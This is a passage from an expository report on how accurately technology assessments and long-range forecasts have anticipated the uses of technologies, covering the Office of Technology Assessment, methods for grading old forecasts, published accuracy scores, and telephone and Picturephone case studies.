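# How well technology assessments have anticipated the uses of new technologies

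## What technology assessments try to foresee

A technology assessment is a study of the likely uses and consequences of a technology, such as a new kind of telephone network or a way of altering genes. It draws on what engineers, economists, companies and affected groups know to try to work out what good and harm will follow if the technology spreads. Its usual readers are legislators and civil servants who have to decide whether to fund the technology, regulate it or leave it alone. Most of the studies relevant to this report are ex ante assessments, meaning that they appeared before the technology was in wide use. A retrospective assessment comes later and compares what people expected with what happened.

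The term "technology assessment" took hold in Washington in the second half of the 1960s. Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut congressman who chaired a House subcommittee on science, did much to define it. In a 1967 statement, which the Congressional Research Service reprints in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, he described it as "a form of policy research which provides a balanced appraisal to the policymaker". He wanted assessors to look for desirable, undesirable and uncertain consequences, and thought the uncertain ones would often need pilot projects before anyone could judge them.

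He also wanted assessors to concentrate on short-term effects that natural science can measure, and to take people's present values and political motives as fixed, because changes in attitude are slow and hard to predict. That rule is less sensible for a technology whose users find their own uses for it than for a study of exhaust fumes.

### Who ordered the studies, and why

Pollution was one reason people wanted technology assessments. Companies and public agencies weigh the gains and losses to themselves when they back or oppose a technology. *The Assessment of Technology*, published in Scientific American, argued that such self-interested analyses tend to miss wider effects, and gave polluted air and deteriorating cities as examples of what had gone wrong.

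Rivalry with the White House probably mattered more. Presidents were sending Congress large, highly technical projects, such as a supersonic airliner and a missile defence system, and Congress had few experts of its own. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often relied on the same scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money. In a 1995 article included in the Office of Technology Assessment's *The OTA Legacy*, the historian Gregory Kunkle concluded that Congress's wish for advice independent of the executive branch was the most important factor in what it did next.

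The economist Larry Ruff told Daddario's subcommittee in 1970 that technology assessment was "conceptually impossible" because societies are too complex for any committee to trace the direct and indirect effects of a technology, even a past one. He preferred to charge polluters a fee and let the market guide technology. Other critics feared that assessors would be too effective at holding technology back, and spoke of "technology arrestment". Daddario replied that the aim was to inform Congress, not to regulate every gadget. Ruff's objection is the more interesting one because old assessments can be used to test it, at least as it applies to foresight. His doubt that anyone can trace the effects of past technologies remains a problem for anyone who grades those assessments.

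The National Science Foundation, the federal agency that pays for much of American basic research, was the first to fund the studies. From 1971 to 1977 it funded 43 technology assessments and 23 other studies, including work on methods and reviews of similar efforts elsewhere in government.

Congress created its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) through the Technology Assessment Act of October 1972, which required the office to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of applications of technology. The office began work in earnest in 1974 under Daddario, who had by then left the House. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, sat on its board and decided which studies went ahead. Its yearly budget grew from $2 million to $21.3 million, and it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents over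 its life.

Peter Blair, an assistant director at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), described how the office usually carried out an assessment in a 1994 speech. A typical assessment took 18 to 24 months and cost about $500,000 before overheads. Staff settled the scope, recruited an advisory panel of experts and interested parties, hired contractors, held workshops and sent drafts to as many as a hundred outside reviewers. They did not ask the panel to agree because, Blair reasoned, Congress would probably not have requested the study if a consensus had been available. The finished report set out options and the consequences of each, but seldom made recommendations. Blair added that nobody had managed to reduce the work to a formula.

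The office drifted away from early warning as committee chairs asked for help with current disputes. Its first study, on generic drugs, began because Senator Edward Kennedy wanted to settle an argument between manufacturers and government experts. A survey for the National Science Foundation, cited by a speaker at a 1975 lawyers' meeting, found the same pattern more widely, with about ten times as many assessments starting from a problem as from a new technology. As a result, far fewer studies ask what people will do with a young technology than the 750 documents might suggest.

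OTA closed on 29 September 1995, after a new Republican majority in Congress cut off its funding. Its critics mainly said that it duplicated the work of other bodies, but also that its reports came too slowly for legislation. Congress did not repeal the 1972 Act, so the office still existed in law but had no staff or money. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, took up part of OTA's work in 2002. It had produced 16 assessments by 2019, when it announced plans to expand its team of analysts from 49 to 140. GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) describes its approach.

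European parliaments continued to set up technology assessment offices while the American office closed. In 1990 Lord Kennet, who chaired the British office's advisory board, initiated a network of six offices called EPTA (European Parliamentary Technology Assessment). *Cross-European Technology Assessment* lists the other founders as the French, German, Dutch and Danish bodies and that of the European Parliament. EPTA now has 12 full members and 11 associates, including GAO. Some are committees of sitting members, some are units inside a parliament's administration, and some are independent institutes. Their subjects have changed with technology, and EPTA lists a German project on the potential and risks of AI agents.

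### Four questions in one report

An assessment can answer four different questions, and readers who do not distinguish them will have trouble judging its quality.

- Will the technology work?
- When will it be available?
- What will people use it for?
- What will follow from that use?

A working prototype largely settles whether a technology works, but when it becomes available also depends on cost, investment and permits. To foresee its use, an assessor has to know what people want and what they would give up for it, which those people may not know themselves. The consequences depend on how many people adopt it and how everyone else adjusts.

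The telephone worked decades before it was widely used. Alexander Graham Bell received his American patent in 1876, and the first exchange was running within two years. According to Elon University's *1870s*, a timeline of the telephone, Bell's system had nearly 600,000 telephones in 1900 and 5.8 million in 1910, and a line crossed the continent in 1915.

A forecaster could have been right about all of that and still not have foreseen how people would use the telephone. Its promoters expected people to use it like the telegraph because it descended from the telegraph, as the sociologist Claude Fischer (1990) recounts in *"Gardez le contact!" L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité*, but customers wanted to chat. One company manager surveyed calls in 1909 and classed 30 percent as "idle gossip", averaging 7.5 minutes each, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

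People in the late 19th century expected the telephone to help criminals and the police, let people move out of the cities, spoil the art of writing and foster world peace. John Carty, AT&T's chief engineer, forecast both technical developments and social consequences. In 1891 he rightly called telephony without wires an interesting possibility. He also wrote that a world telephone system would require a common language or understanding of languages, and would join humanity in one brotherhood.

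Accounts of famous failures of foresight often leave unclear what the forecaster got wrong. Late in 1876 William Orton, the president of the telegraph company Western Union, refused to buy Bell's telephone patents for $100,000, which American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* treats as the worst decision in American business history. The refusal alone does not show whether Orton doubted the device, expected it to take too long, or could not see who would want it. These are different mistakes, and forecasters would learn something different from each.

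The answers also build on one another. If an assessor has a four-in-five chance of getting each one right, given that the earlier ones were right, the chance of getting all four right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. These figures are only illustrative, and an assessor can be wrong about the use and still predict a consequence correctly. But the dependence between answers is a reason to expect the later ones to be less accurate, even without the added difficulty of predicting people rather than machines.

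### How assessors work

Assessors have relied on a handful of methods, often several in the same study.

The best-known form of expert survey is the Delphi survey. Organisers put the same questions to a panel in rounds, showing members the group's anonymous answers and letting them revise their own. The result is usually a date or a probability. Anonymity stops a senior figure from swaying the others, but it doesn't help when the whole panel overlooks the same thing.

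A trend curve extends past figures into the future. A substitution curve is an S-shaped trend curve that shows the share of an old technology's work that a new one has taken over. In the standard version, the Fisher-Pry model, the new technology's share f follows f / (1 − f) = exp(k(t − t₀)), where t₀ is the year in which the share reaches one half and k sets the speed. If the share climbs from 1 to 10 percent in five years, f / (1 − f) has grown elevenfold, and the model gives a share of 55 percent after five more years and 93 percent after another five.

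The substitution model projects a new technology's spread from only two data points and assumes that the job it does will stay the same. The curve can show how fast optical fibre will replace copper wire, but not what fibre will do that copper never did. Lawton (1988), writing on the modernisation of telephone networks, attributed some of the model's popularity among telephone utilities to its ability to depict exponential growth in the new technology, at a time when utilities were positioning themselves for deregulated markets.

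To make a list of potential services, assessors write down everything the technology could carry, such as news, shopping or banking, and may then ask experts or households which items look most promising. This method comes closest to studying use directly, but the listed services tend to be things people already do by other means.

A scenario is a connected story about one possible future. Assessors normally write several, for instance one with fast economic growth and one with slow growth, and nobody has to believe that any one of them will come true. Scenarios are useful because writing one forces the assessor to explain how the parts of that future fit together.

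In a hazard review, specialists ask how a technology could fail or how somebody could abuse it, how bad the result would be, and what might prevent it. As early as 1971, the research service of the Library of Congress wrote that assessment requires people to foresee and avoid catastrophic consequences before a new technology becomes entrenched. A hazard review can establish that a harm is possible without showing that anyone will cause it. This matters a good deal when the harm is misuse, meaning deliberate use of the technology to hurt people.

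### Forecast and foresight

A forecast is a statement about the future that is specific enough to check. For example, "A third of households will bank from home by 1990", written in 1980, is a forecast with a ten-year horizon. Foresight is organised thinking about several possible futures without committing to any of them. Scenarios normally belong to foresight, while substitution curves produce forecasts. A list of services can be either, depending on whether its author says that people will use them or only that they could.

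Many assessors have avoided presenting their work as forecasting. Daddario wrote that assessment was not technological forecasting, although it would use prediction to identify possible consequences. Walter Baer, in *Telecommunications Technology in the 1980s*, described advances he thought readers could expect in that decade, but said he was offering neither a forecast nor an assessment. There is a reasonable argument that assessments serve to inform choices and should not be judged as predictions.

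Legislators read technology assessments to find out what is coming. Pew Research Center (2005) observes that many people who try to foresee a technology's effects hope to improve social choices, while others hope to profit. Forecasts can improve those choices only if they bear some relation to what later happens. Cautious wording makes assessments hard to test. The claim that home banking "could" spread cannot be proved wrong, and the claim that it will spread if Congress changes the law can be proved wrong only if Congress does so. A fair test therefore has to pick out the statements that later events could have contradicted.

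This report examines how often technology assessments correctly forecast what people would use a technology for and what would follow from that use. Judging the forecasts of use requires counting both how many of the forecast uses came about and how many of the uses that came about were forecast. A short, cautious list can do well on the first count and badly on the second. Telecommunications, computing, the internet and genetic engineering are old enough for both counts. Artificial intelligence is harder to judge because forecast horizons are short and the technology is still changing. But governments are already basing rules on lists of its expected uses and misuses, and the accuracy of earlier lists is some of the best evidence of how far to trust them.

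## How old forecasts are graded, and the scores

Grading an old assessment takes several steps, and reasonable graders can disagree at any of them. Published scores for technology forecasts range from 14 to 89 percent correct. Some of that spread reflects the forecasters' skill, but much of it comes from what the graders decided to count.

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, looked at old forecasting exercises to learn how accurate forecasts tend to be at horizons of ten years or more. He mainly found that it is difficult to learn much from them. Forecasters had worded their statements loosely, rarely gave probabilities and had little reason to expect that anyone would check. He looked for a study of a large, varied set of long-range forecasts that avoided these problems and did not find one. The existing studies are still informative, but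 only to a reader who knows how the graders judged the forecasts.

### From a document to a score

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) has the most detailed account of the procedure. Muehlhauser commissioned the study from an engineering consultancy.

To grade old forecasts, Mullins's team first extracted 769 statements about technology, population, the economy and similar subjects from 16 publications that appeared between 1964 and 2000. The team took as many statements from each document as it could, because choosing only the memorable ones would have favored striking successes and failures. It also split compound statements. For example, a prediction that there will be more error messages and that they will be more helpful became two forecasts, one of which was simply that there will be error messages. This is reasonable for record-keeping, but it makes it easier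 for the forecaster to score well.

Each statement then needs a wording that later events could contradict. Mullins used a lexicon for this, in which "few" means three, "soon" means within one to five years, and "substantial" growth means more than 30 percent. "Will", "should" and "likely" all count as a forecast that the thing will happen, whereas "may", "could" and "perhaps" count as no forecast. These values are debatable, but a fixed lexicon at least stops a grader from reading "soon" more generously for forecasts that came true than for those that didn't.

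Graders also need a rule for dates, because few events happen in exactly the forecast year. Mullins allowed an error of 30 percent of the horizon in either direction. Under this rule, a 1990 forecast for 2000 is right if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. A thirty-year forecast is allowed nine years either way, a window of 19 years.

Mullins tested how forgiving that is by calculating how often a blind guess would succeed. Mullins assumed that the event was equally likely to fall in any of 59 years, the sum of the longest horizon in the sample (36 years) and the largest error (23 years). A guess with a horizon of t years then succeeds with probability (1 + 0.6t) / 59. The probability is 12 percent for a ten-year guess, 32 percent for a thirty-year guess, and 21 percent on average over all horizons from 1 to 36 years. Muehlhauser, writing for Open Philanthropy, did not find this baseline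 convincing. The choice of 59 years is arbitrary, but the calculation shows how much a longer horizon raises a blind guess's chance of success.

Graders then have to find out what happened. Mullins's team looked for two independent sources for each forecast and settled 435 of the 761 it considered specific enough to grade. It dropped the rest for lack of time or good enough information. The United Nations counts people and tonnes of grain every year, but nobody keeps regular statistics on what people talk about on the telephone, so the graded sample probably underrepresents forecasts about how people use technologies.

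Graders need judges when statistics can't settle whether a forecast came true. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) asked ten senior civilian scientists of the US Army to judge forecasts about battlefield equipment, and let them skip statements outside their fields. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight people from industry and universities to judge 100 innovations that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*.

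The last step is to combine the judges' marks. Albright's judges used a five-point scale of "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?", and Albright counted a forecast as right if its average mark was "Okay" or better. Averaging isn't strictly valid for marks that only express a ranking, though it probably made little difference here. Kott and Perconti instead took the prevailing opinion and gave special weight to the judges who knew the field best.

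### Precision, recall and probabilities

The usual score is the share of forecasts that came true. For a list of forecast uses, that share is the precision:

precision = (forecast uses that came about) / (all forecast uses)

Precision ignores everything the assessor failed to mention. Recall takes it into account:

recall = (forecast uses that came about) / (all uses that came about)

A hypothetical assessment of a new home terminal lists ten uses. Twenty years later, people use the terminal in fifteen important ways, including six from the list. Precision, the share of listed uses that came about, is 6/10, or 60 percent. Recall, the share of important actual uses that were on the list, is 6/15, or 40 percent.

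An assessor can raise precision by accepting lower recall, or the reverse. If the list had held only the three safest predictions and all three had come about, precision would have been 100 percent and recall 20 percent. A list of forty uses, twelve of which came about, would have had a precision of 30 percent and a recall of 80 percent.

Recall is also much harder to measure than precision. To measure precision, the grader needs the old document and some knowledge of what happened to each item in it. To measure recall, the grader has to draw up the list of fifteen uses, which can be done in many ways. Counting books, clothes and groceries as three kinds of shopping instead of one changes the denominator. So the grader should write the list before reading the assessment. Weighting the uses would also make sense, because missing the one that fills half of people's time is worse than missing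 a minor one.

If forecasters attach a probability to each statement, graders can use the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts:

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to forecast i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event 80 percent scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not, while one who answers 50 percent to everything always scores 0.25. Forecasters can expect to score best by stating the probability they really believe. If two people are each right half the time, a plain count of correct forecasts rates them equally, but the Brier score favors the one who claimed 50 percent confidence over the one who claimed 90 percent.

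Old assessments seldom allow this calculation because they use words such as "possibly" or "likely" instead of probabilities, or give no indication of confidence. Kahn and Wiener came close to giving probabilities when they wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) took this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive by 2000, and about 45 did. If they gave each item 90 percent, their Brier score is 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45, and at 95 percent it is 0.50. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 they would have received for giving every item 50 percent.

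On a more generous reading, Kahn and Wiener meant only that nearly all the items had a "great likelihood" of arriving. If that means 65 percent, the score is 0.29, still worse than 0.25. Muehlhauser leaned towards the harsher reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds of up to about 83 percent, and items on the main list should be likelier than that. Kahn and Wiener did write that they were not trying to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, a defence assessors have used ever since.

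### Where grading goes wrong

Vague wording is the most obvious problem. A 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 is either right or wrong. Muehlhauser contrasted forecasts like that with one from 1964, that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, where it's unclear how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Another 1964 forecast was for a central data store with "wide access" some time between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet makes it true in different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

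Conditional forecasts, such as one that home banking will spread if Congress changes the law, are also hard to grade. Kott and Perconti deleted the condition from such statements, so that "X is possible by 2020 if research goes well" became "X will be available by 2020", which penalizes careful authors. Mullins excluded forecasts of the form "because of X, Y will happen", arguing that nobody can verify them. Larry Ruff told Daddario's subcommittee something similar in 1970 about tracing the effects of technology. Both grading methods are defensible for a list of gadgets, but conditional and causal statements are usually the main content of a technology assessment, and removing them leaves only the background to grade.

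A warning can also prevent the harm it predicts. Suppose an assessor writes that thieves will use a new payment network to empty people's accounts. The banks read this and add a second password, and the thefts never happen. A grader who looks only at outcomes will record a miss, although the assessment did what Daddario hoped assessments would do. Checking whether places that ignored the warning suffered the harm can help. Anyone whose warning didn't come true could claim that it prevented the harm, so a grader should accept the claim only with evidence that somebody took the precaution.

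The old forecasts that survive are also a skewed sample, because people reprint the brilliant and the ridiculous ones and forget the rest. Muehlhauser noticed that writers who believe in long-range forecasting tend to list a few forecasts that look prescient, while sceptics list a few that failed badly. In 2014 journalists celebrated the forecasts Isaac Asimov had made fifty years earlier, but Kott and Perconti knew of nobody who had scored them. One way to avoid this bias is to choose forecasters for reasons unrelated to their record. Holden Karnofsky did this on his blog, Cold Takes, by picking Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction.

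Hindsight can lead graders to read later technology into old forecasts, and they may not notice themselves doing it. Japan's government has surveyed experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971. Yokoo (2011) reviewed the results in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* and observed that each of the first five surveys had included services over a network "as we see today provided by the Internet", although none used that word. One item from 1971 was a worldwide system for booking transport and rooms in large hotels, which the experts expected by 1980. A reader in 2011 could see the internet in that item, but the experts were probably picturing terminals in travel agencies.

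Graders can reduce hindsight bias by writing down what would count as a hit before they look up the outcome. This doesn't help them judge how difficult the forecast was, because events look easier to foresee after they have happened. To judge difficulty, they need a baseline from the time of the forecast, such as a poll of educated people or a simple extension of the existing trend, and hardly anyone collected one.

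The political scientist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these faults in his studies of expert political judgement. He fixed the possible answers in advance, so he knew what random guessing would score. But the results he published in 2005 were mostly for forecasts of five years or less, and they covered topics such as election results and defence budgets, so we can learn little from them about how well anyone foresees the uses of a technology.

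### The scores

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, one of the early attempts at a large count, George Wise (1976) compared predictions that Americans made in that period with what happened, and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. He sorted the predictions into 18 fields. According to a textbook chapter, O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, the share of correct predictions ranged from 18 percent for housing to 78 percent for new materials, with a median of 45 percent and the middle half of the fields between 38 and 51 percent. The ranking of the fields is shaky because the extremes rest on small numbers, about 4 right out of 22 for housing and 14 out of 18 for materials.

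Wise also found that experts' forecasts were barely more accurate than other people's, even in their own specialities, and that people forecast the effects of technology significantly less accurately than technical change itself. The second result is to be expected if forecasting a technology's effects depends on forecasting whether it will work and who will use it.

Albright's panel reached a similar overall figure, judging about 45 of Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations good and timely. Cheap worldwide communication and "pervasive business use of computers" were among the highest rated, while human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for excavation were rated lowest. Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80 percent right, and no other field did much better than half. Albright's explanation was that the cost of computing and communication was already falling steadily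 in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extrapolate.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes of forecasts were associated with accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. With the 30 percent window, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 percent of longer-range forecasts. Quantitative methods were the most accurate, but expert forecasts had the highest number of predicted events that eventually happened. The researchers concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

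Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later found that 36 percent of 423 long-range forecasts had succeeded, after the team removed 12 outliers. Trend curves and other quantitative extrapolations succeeded 49 percent of the time, and expert judgement 17 percent. The horizon made little difference in this sample. Ten-year forecasts succeeded 34 percent of the time, and forecasts of more than twenty years 37 percent.

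That last result is less reassuring than it looks because the window for counting a forecast as correct widens with the horizon. Mullins calculated that a blind guess succeeds 12 percent of the time at ten years and between 23 and 38 percent of the time beyond twenty. The ten-year forecasts therefore did far better than guessing, and the longest ones perhaps only slightly better. Mullins's conclusion that all the methods beat an uninformed guess doesn't follow, because the statistical test could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing. Expert judgement succeeded 17 percent of the time, against 21 percent for guessing, and the test merely failed to show that it was worse.

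Kott and Perconti reached a much more favorable conclusion. They drew 81 statements from five works from the 1990s that described warfare in about 2020, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Their judges gave 637 ratings on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. On looser measures, 81 percent of the statements were at least half true and 89 percent pointed to a promising direction for research. Statements about sensors, computing and command averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and protection.

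The low score for weapons is partly due to how Kott and Perconti built their list. Line-of-sight weapons have the lowest average of any category, at 0.50, but the category has only nine forecasts, and four of them form two contradictory pairs. In one pair, the first forecast says laser weapons will not be available on vehicles or aircraft, and the second says a laser on an aircraft will shoot down other aircraft. The other pair is about electromagnetic guns. One forecast in each pair was bound to fail.

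Kott and Perconti pointed to one other study with a thirty-year horizon, in which a 1981 panel predicted which of 18 developments in mental health care would occur. It was right about 13 of them, or 72 percent. The panel expected nine to happen and nine not to, so its score, unlike most, can be compared with chance. Coin tosses would do at least as well about one time in twenty.

The Japanese surveys show most clearly how much the grading rule matters. Panels of experts graded the 4,320 topics in the first five surveys, some of them repeats, as fully, partially or not realised. Yokoo reports that about 70 percent were at least partially realised. The panels ignored the forecast dates, and they were generous with "partially". For example, in 1992 the experts forecast artificial intelligence that mimics human thought processes for 2017, and at the end of 2009 the panel had already marked it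 as partially realised.

By contrast, a team at HSE University in Moscow found that only 25 percent of transport forecasts came true, according to the university's *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation*. *Evaluating Delphi survey accuracy in transportation* (Niyazov, Maibakh and colleagues, 2026) checked 167 topics from the Japanese surveys of 1992, 1997 and 2001, ranging from high-speed rail to driverless vehicles, for a total of 647 observations. Transport is a hard field to forecast, and Yokoo's panels also gave it low marks. But the HSE team also seems to have graded the experts on the dates they predicted, since the share of correct forecasts changed between rounds of the same survey, when only the experts' answers could change.

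Accuracy fell from 26.4 percent after the first round to 23.4 percent after the second. A gap that small is weak evidence that the second round did harm, but it's a good sign that the round did not help, even though a Delphi survey is designed around it. The extra round does produce agreement. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba report that in a later Japanese survey the range of answers narrowed for about half of the topics, while the median date moved for only about a fifth, usually to two or three years later. Olesia Maibakh of the HSE team suspects that feedback pushes people to conform and drives out unusual answers that may be correct. In 1997, for instance, just before the announcement of Dolly the sheep, the Japanese experts forecast the cloning of livestock from body cells for 2015.

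The HSE researchers also found that forecasts were least accurate for technologies in the middle of their development, when they first come into practical use, and more accurate for early research and for technologies that were already spreading. The researchers' explanation is that products in the middle stage often fail for economic reasons, and that it is hard to tell which of several workable solutions buyers will prefer, as with battery and hydrogen cars. This is awkward for technology assessment because legislators often start asking questions at about this stage.

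| Study | Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or on the way | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations, from 1967 for 2000 | Average mark of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology events with a forecast year | Within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 423 long-range forecasts in six domains | Within 30% of the horizon | 36% |
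| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies for 2020 | Tested, on sale or in trial use anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% on average |
| Yokoo | 4,320 Japanese survey topics | Fully or partially realised, at any date | About 70% |
| Niyazov and colleagues | 167 Japanese transport topics | Realised, apparently with the date counted | 25% |

The lowest scores come from graders who held the forecaster to a date, and the two highest come from graders who gave partial credit and accepted technologies that arrived earlier than forecast. Forecasts about computers and communication score well in almost every study. Fye and colleagues found the same for computers and robotics but could not explain it from their data.

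### Arrival and use

These graders mostly asked whether a technology had arrived. Kott and Perconti made this a rule. They counted a forecast as true if, in any technologically developed country, a working system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use even as an experiment. They deliberately ignored how widely armies had fielded it, arguing that this depends on wars and politics, and recommended that other graders do the same because readiness is easier to judge than adoption. That is reasonable for someone deciding which research to fund, but it means a forecast of a laser-guided tank shell counts as true once the shell passes its trials, even if no army ever buys it.

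Albright's high score for computers has a similar limit. The forecast of "pervasive business use of computers" was right, but it didn't specify whether businesses would use them for payroll, letters or watching their staff. A forecaster can infer from falling prices that there will be more computing without knowing what people will use it for.

Some of the Japanese topics deal more directly with uses. In 1987 the experts expected electronic newspapers, broadcast by satellite or from ground transmitters, to be in wide use by 2001. A decade earlier they had forecast that people would be programming computers by voice by 1996. Yokoo attributes both failures to low need rather than technical difficulty. Technical problems were the most common reason for failure overall, but the graders assigned these reasons afterwards, and it can be hard to tell whether a product failed because nobody wanted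 it or because it wasn't good enough.

None of these studies measured recall, the share of actual technologies or uses that had been forecast. Kott and Perconti acknowledged that they had not counted the technologies that appeared without a forecast, and wrote that failing to foresee one is "just as serious" as wrongly predicting one. Yokoo accepted that the surveys may have missed important technologies. Recall went unmeasured because all the studies started with an old document and checked what became of its contents. Measuring it means starting with what people do now and searching the old documents for it. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool's study of the telephone and a study of 1990s predictions about the internet get closer to how people use a technology, though each covers only one.

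## The telephone and its successors

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool studied who had foreseen the telephone's effects on society, and by what methods. He covered the years from 1876 to the Second World War, first in an essay for *The Social Impact of the Telephone* (1977) and then in the book *Forecasting the Telephone* (Pool 1982). He collected what inventors, telephone managers, journalists, reformers, historians and sociologists had written, and compared it with what happened on subjects from crime to the growth of cities. Elon University later ran a similar exercise on predictions about the internet.

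The people building the telephone system made the best forecasts of its uses. In 1878, most telephones came in pairs on a private wire. That year Alexander Graham Bell wrote from London to the organisers of a new telephone company and described a system in which wires would run from houses, shops and factories to a central office that could connect any two of them, and further lines would link cities. Pool concluded that the best forecasters combined technical knowledge with market analysis, as Bell had.

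The forecasts that the telephone would defeat crime came from journalists and reformers, not from the telephone's developers or experts in law enforcement. They failed, perhaps because a householder can telephone the police but a burglar can also telephone the house to check that nobody is in. Other writers expected the telephone to help criminals, so one side would have seemed right whatever happened. Pool was disappointed that journalists, historians and social scientists had produced very few significant forecasts of the telephone's social effects.

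Some forecasts were still hard to grade a century later. People had expected the telephone to let city dwellers move out, and many did, but Pool argued that it also helped firms crowd into skyscrapers, where messengers could not have carried all the messages. "Post-diction is almost as hard as prediction", he wrote, in a passage that American Heritage quotes.

### Pool's rule before the outcome is known

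Pool looked for what the successful forecasters had in common after he knew which forecasts had come true. To be useful in advance, his rule would also have to exclude people who were wrong, but some of the most famous of them fit it.

William Orton of Western Union had much better market data than Bell. His company sent nearly 20 million telegrams in 1876, more than four times as many as a decade earlier, through over 7,000 offices. If he judged that customers were content with telegrams, these figures supported him. William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, argued in 1878 that America needed the telephone more than Britain did, because Britain had plenty of messengers and errand boys. He mistakenly treated the telephone as a replacement for sending a boy with a note. Bell also had an advantage over both men because he and his colleagues went on to build the network he had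 described.

A weaker version of the rule does work in advance. Anyone in the 1880s could have set aside forecasts that didn't explain who would pay for the telephone or how the predicted effect would come about. This would have ruled out the prediction that the telephone would end crime and John Carty's prediction that it would bring universal brotherhood.

Carty could have checked his hope against the telegraph. In 1858 President James Buchanan had welcomed the first transatlantic telegraph cable as a possible bond of perpetual peace. That cable failed within weeks, but its 1866 successor had been carrying messages for about 25 years by Carty's time without noticeably making nations more peaceful. In *A Retrospective Technology Assessment*, Vary Coates and Bernard Finn (1979) studied the 1866 cable in the same way that Pool studied the telephone.

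Even forecasters who met Pool's standard missed how people would use the telephone. Bell and his successors foresaw the network much better than the conversations people would have on it. The telephone companies had the best engineers and salesmen in the industry. Their advertisements, according to the University of Houston, recommended the telephone for news, grocery orders and urgent messages, and the companies complained about frivolous calls. They did not start selling it as a way of keeping in touch until the 1920s.

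### The telephone newspaper

Many people in the 19th century expected the telephone to be used as radio later was. When Bell showed it to the judges at the Philadelphia centennial exhibition in June 1876, they heard a recitation of Hamlet's soliloquy rather than a two-way conversation. The first transmission from Boston to New York was "Yankee Doodle," played on an organ for an audience. The novelist Edward Bellamy imagined people at home choosing among the day's entertainments in every city on Earth.

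Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in Budapest in 1893, and it eventually had more than 6,000 subscribers. They could listen to news, sports reports, share prices and parliamentary proceedings during the day, and to plays, concerts and lectures in the evening. Some connected the receiver to a phonograph that started recording at the first sound, so that they could hear the news later.

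Radio ended telephone broadcasting, mostly because of cost. A telephone company has to run a separate wire to every subscriber, which is unnecessary when they all hear the same programme. A radio station can reach another listener at no extra cost.

Puskas passes Pool's test easily. The technology worked, and he already had thousands of paying customers, which most forecasters lack. Anyone who extrapolated from Budapest in 1900 would have been right that people wanted concerts and news at home, but wrong to assume that a wire would remain the only way to deliver them.

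The grade such a forecast gets depends on how the grader words it. "People will listen to concerts at home" is correct, while "people will listen to concerts by telephone" was correct in Budapest for about thirty years and then no longer was. A reader who watches films on a mobile phone might give Bellamy full credit, with the same hindsight that leads people to see the internet in Japanese surveys from 1971.

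### The Picturephone

In 1878 the journalist Kate Field predicted that two people talking by telephone hundreds of miles apart would one day see each other. AT&T had a prototype videophone by the late 1950s and exhibited it at the New York World's Fair in 1964. That year it also opened public booths in New York, Chicago and Washington, charging $16 to $27 for three minutes, but few people used them. In 1970 it introduced an improved Picturephone for offices and homes, starting in Pittsburgh.

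Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* reports that AT&T officials predicted 100,000 Picturephone subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. Digital Trends gives a lower forecast for 1975, of 50,000 sets in 25 cities, but also gives a million for 1980. NYU Poly Archives' *The Picturephone Mod II* quotes AT&T as saying that "with perhaps one million sets in use", the service "may be a billion dollar business by 1980". Under the lexicon Mullins used for grading, "perhaps" and "may" would keep this statement from counting as a forecast. However, AT&T spent about $500 million developing the product, which is better evidence of what it believed than its cautious wording.

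A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 Picturephones. By 1973, according to Engadget, about 450 were in use, less than half of one percent of the number forecast for 1975. AT&T gave up trying to market the service nationally in 1973.

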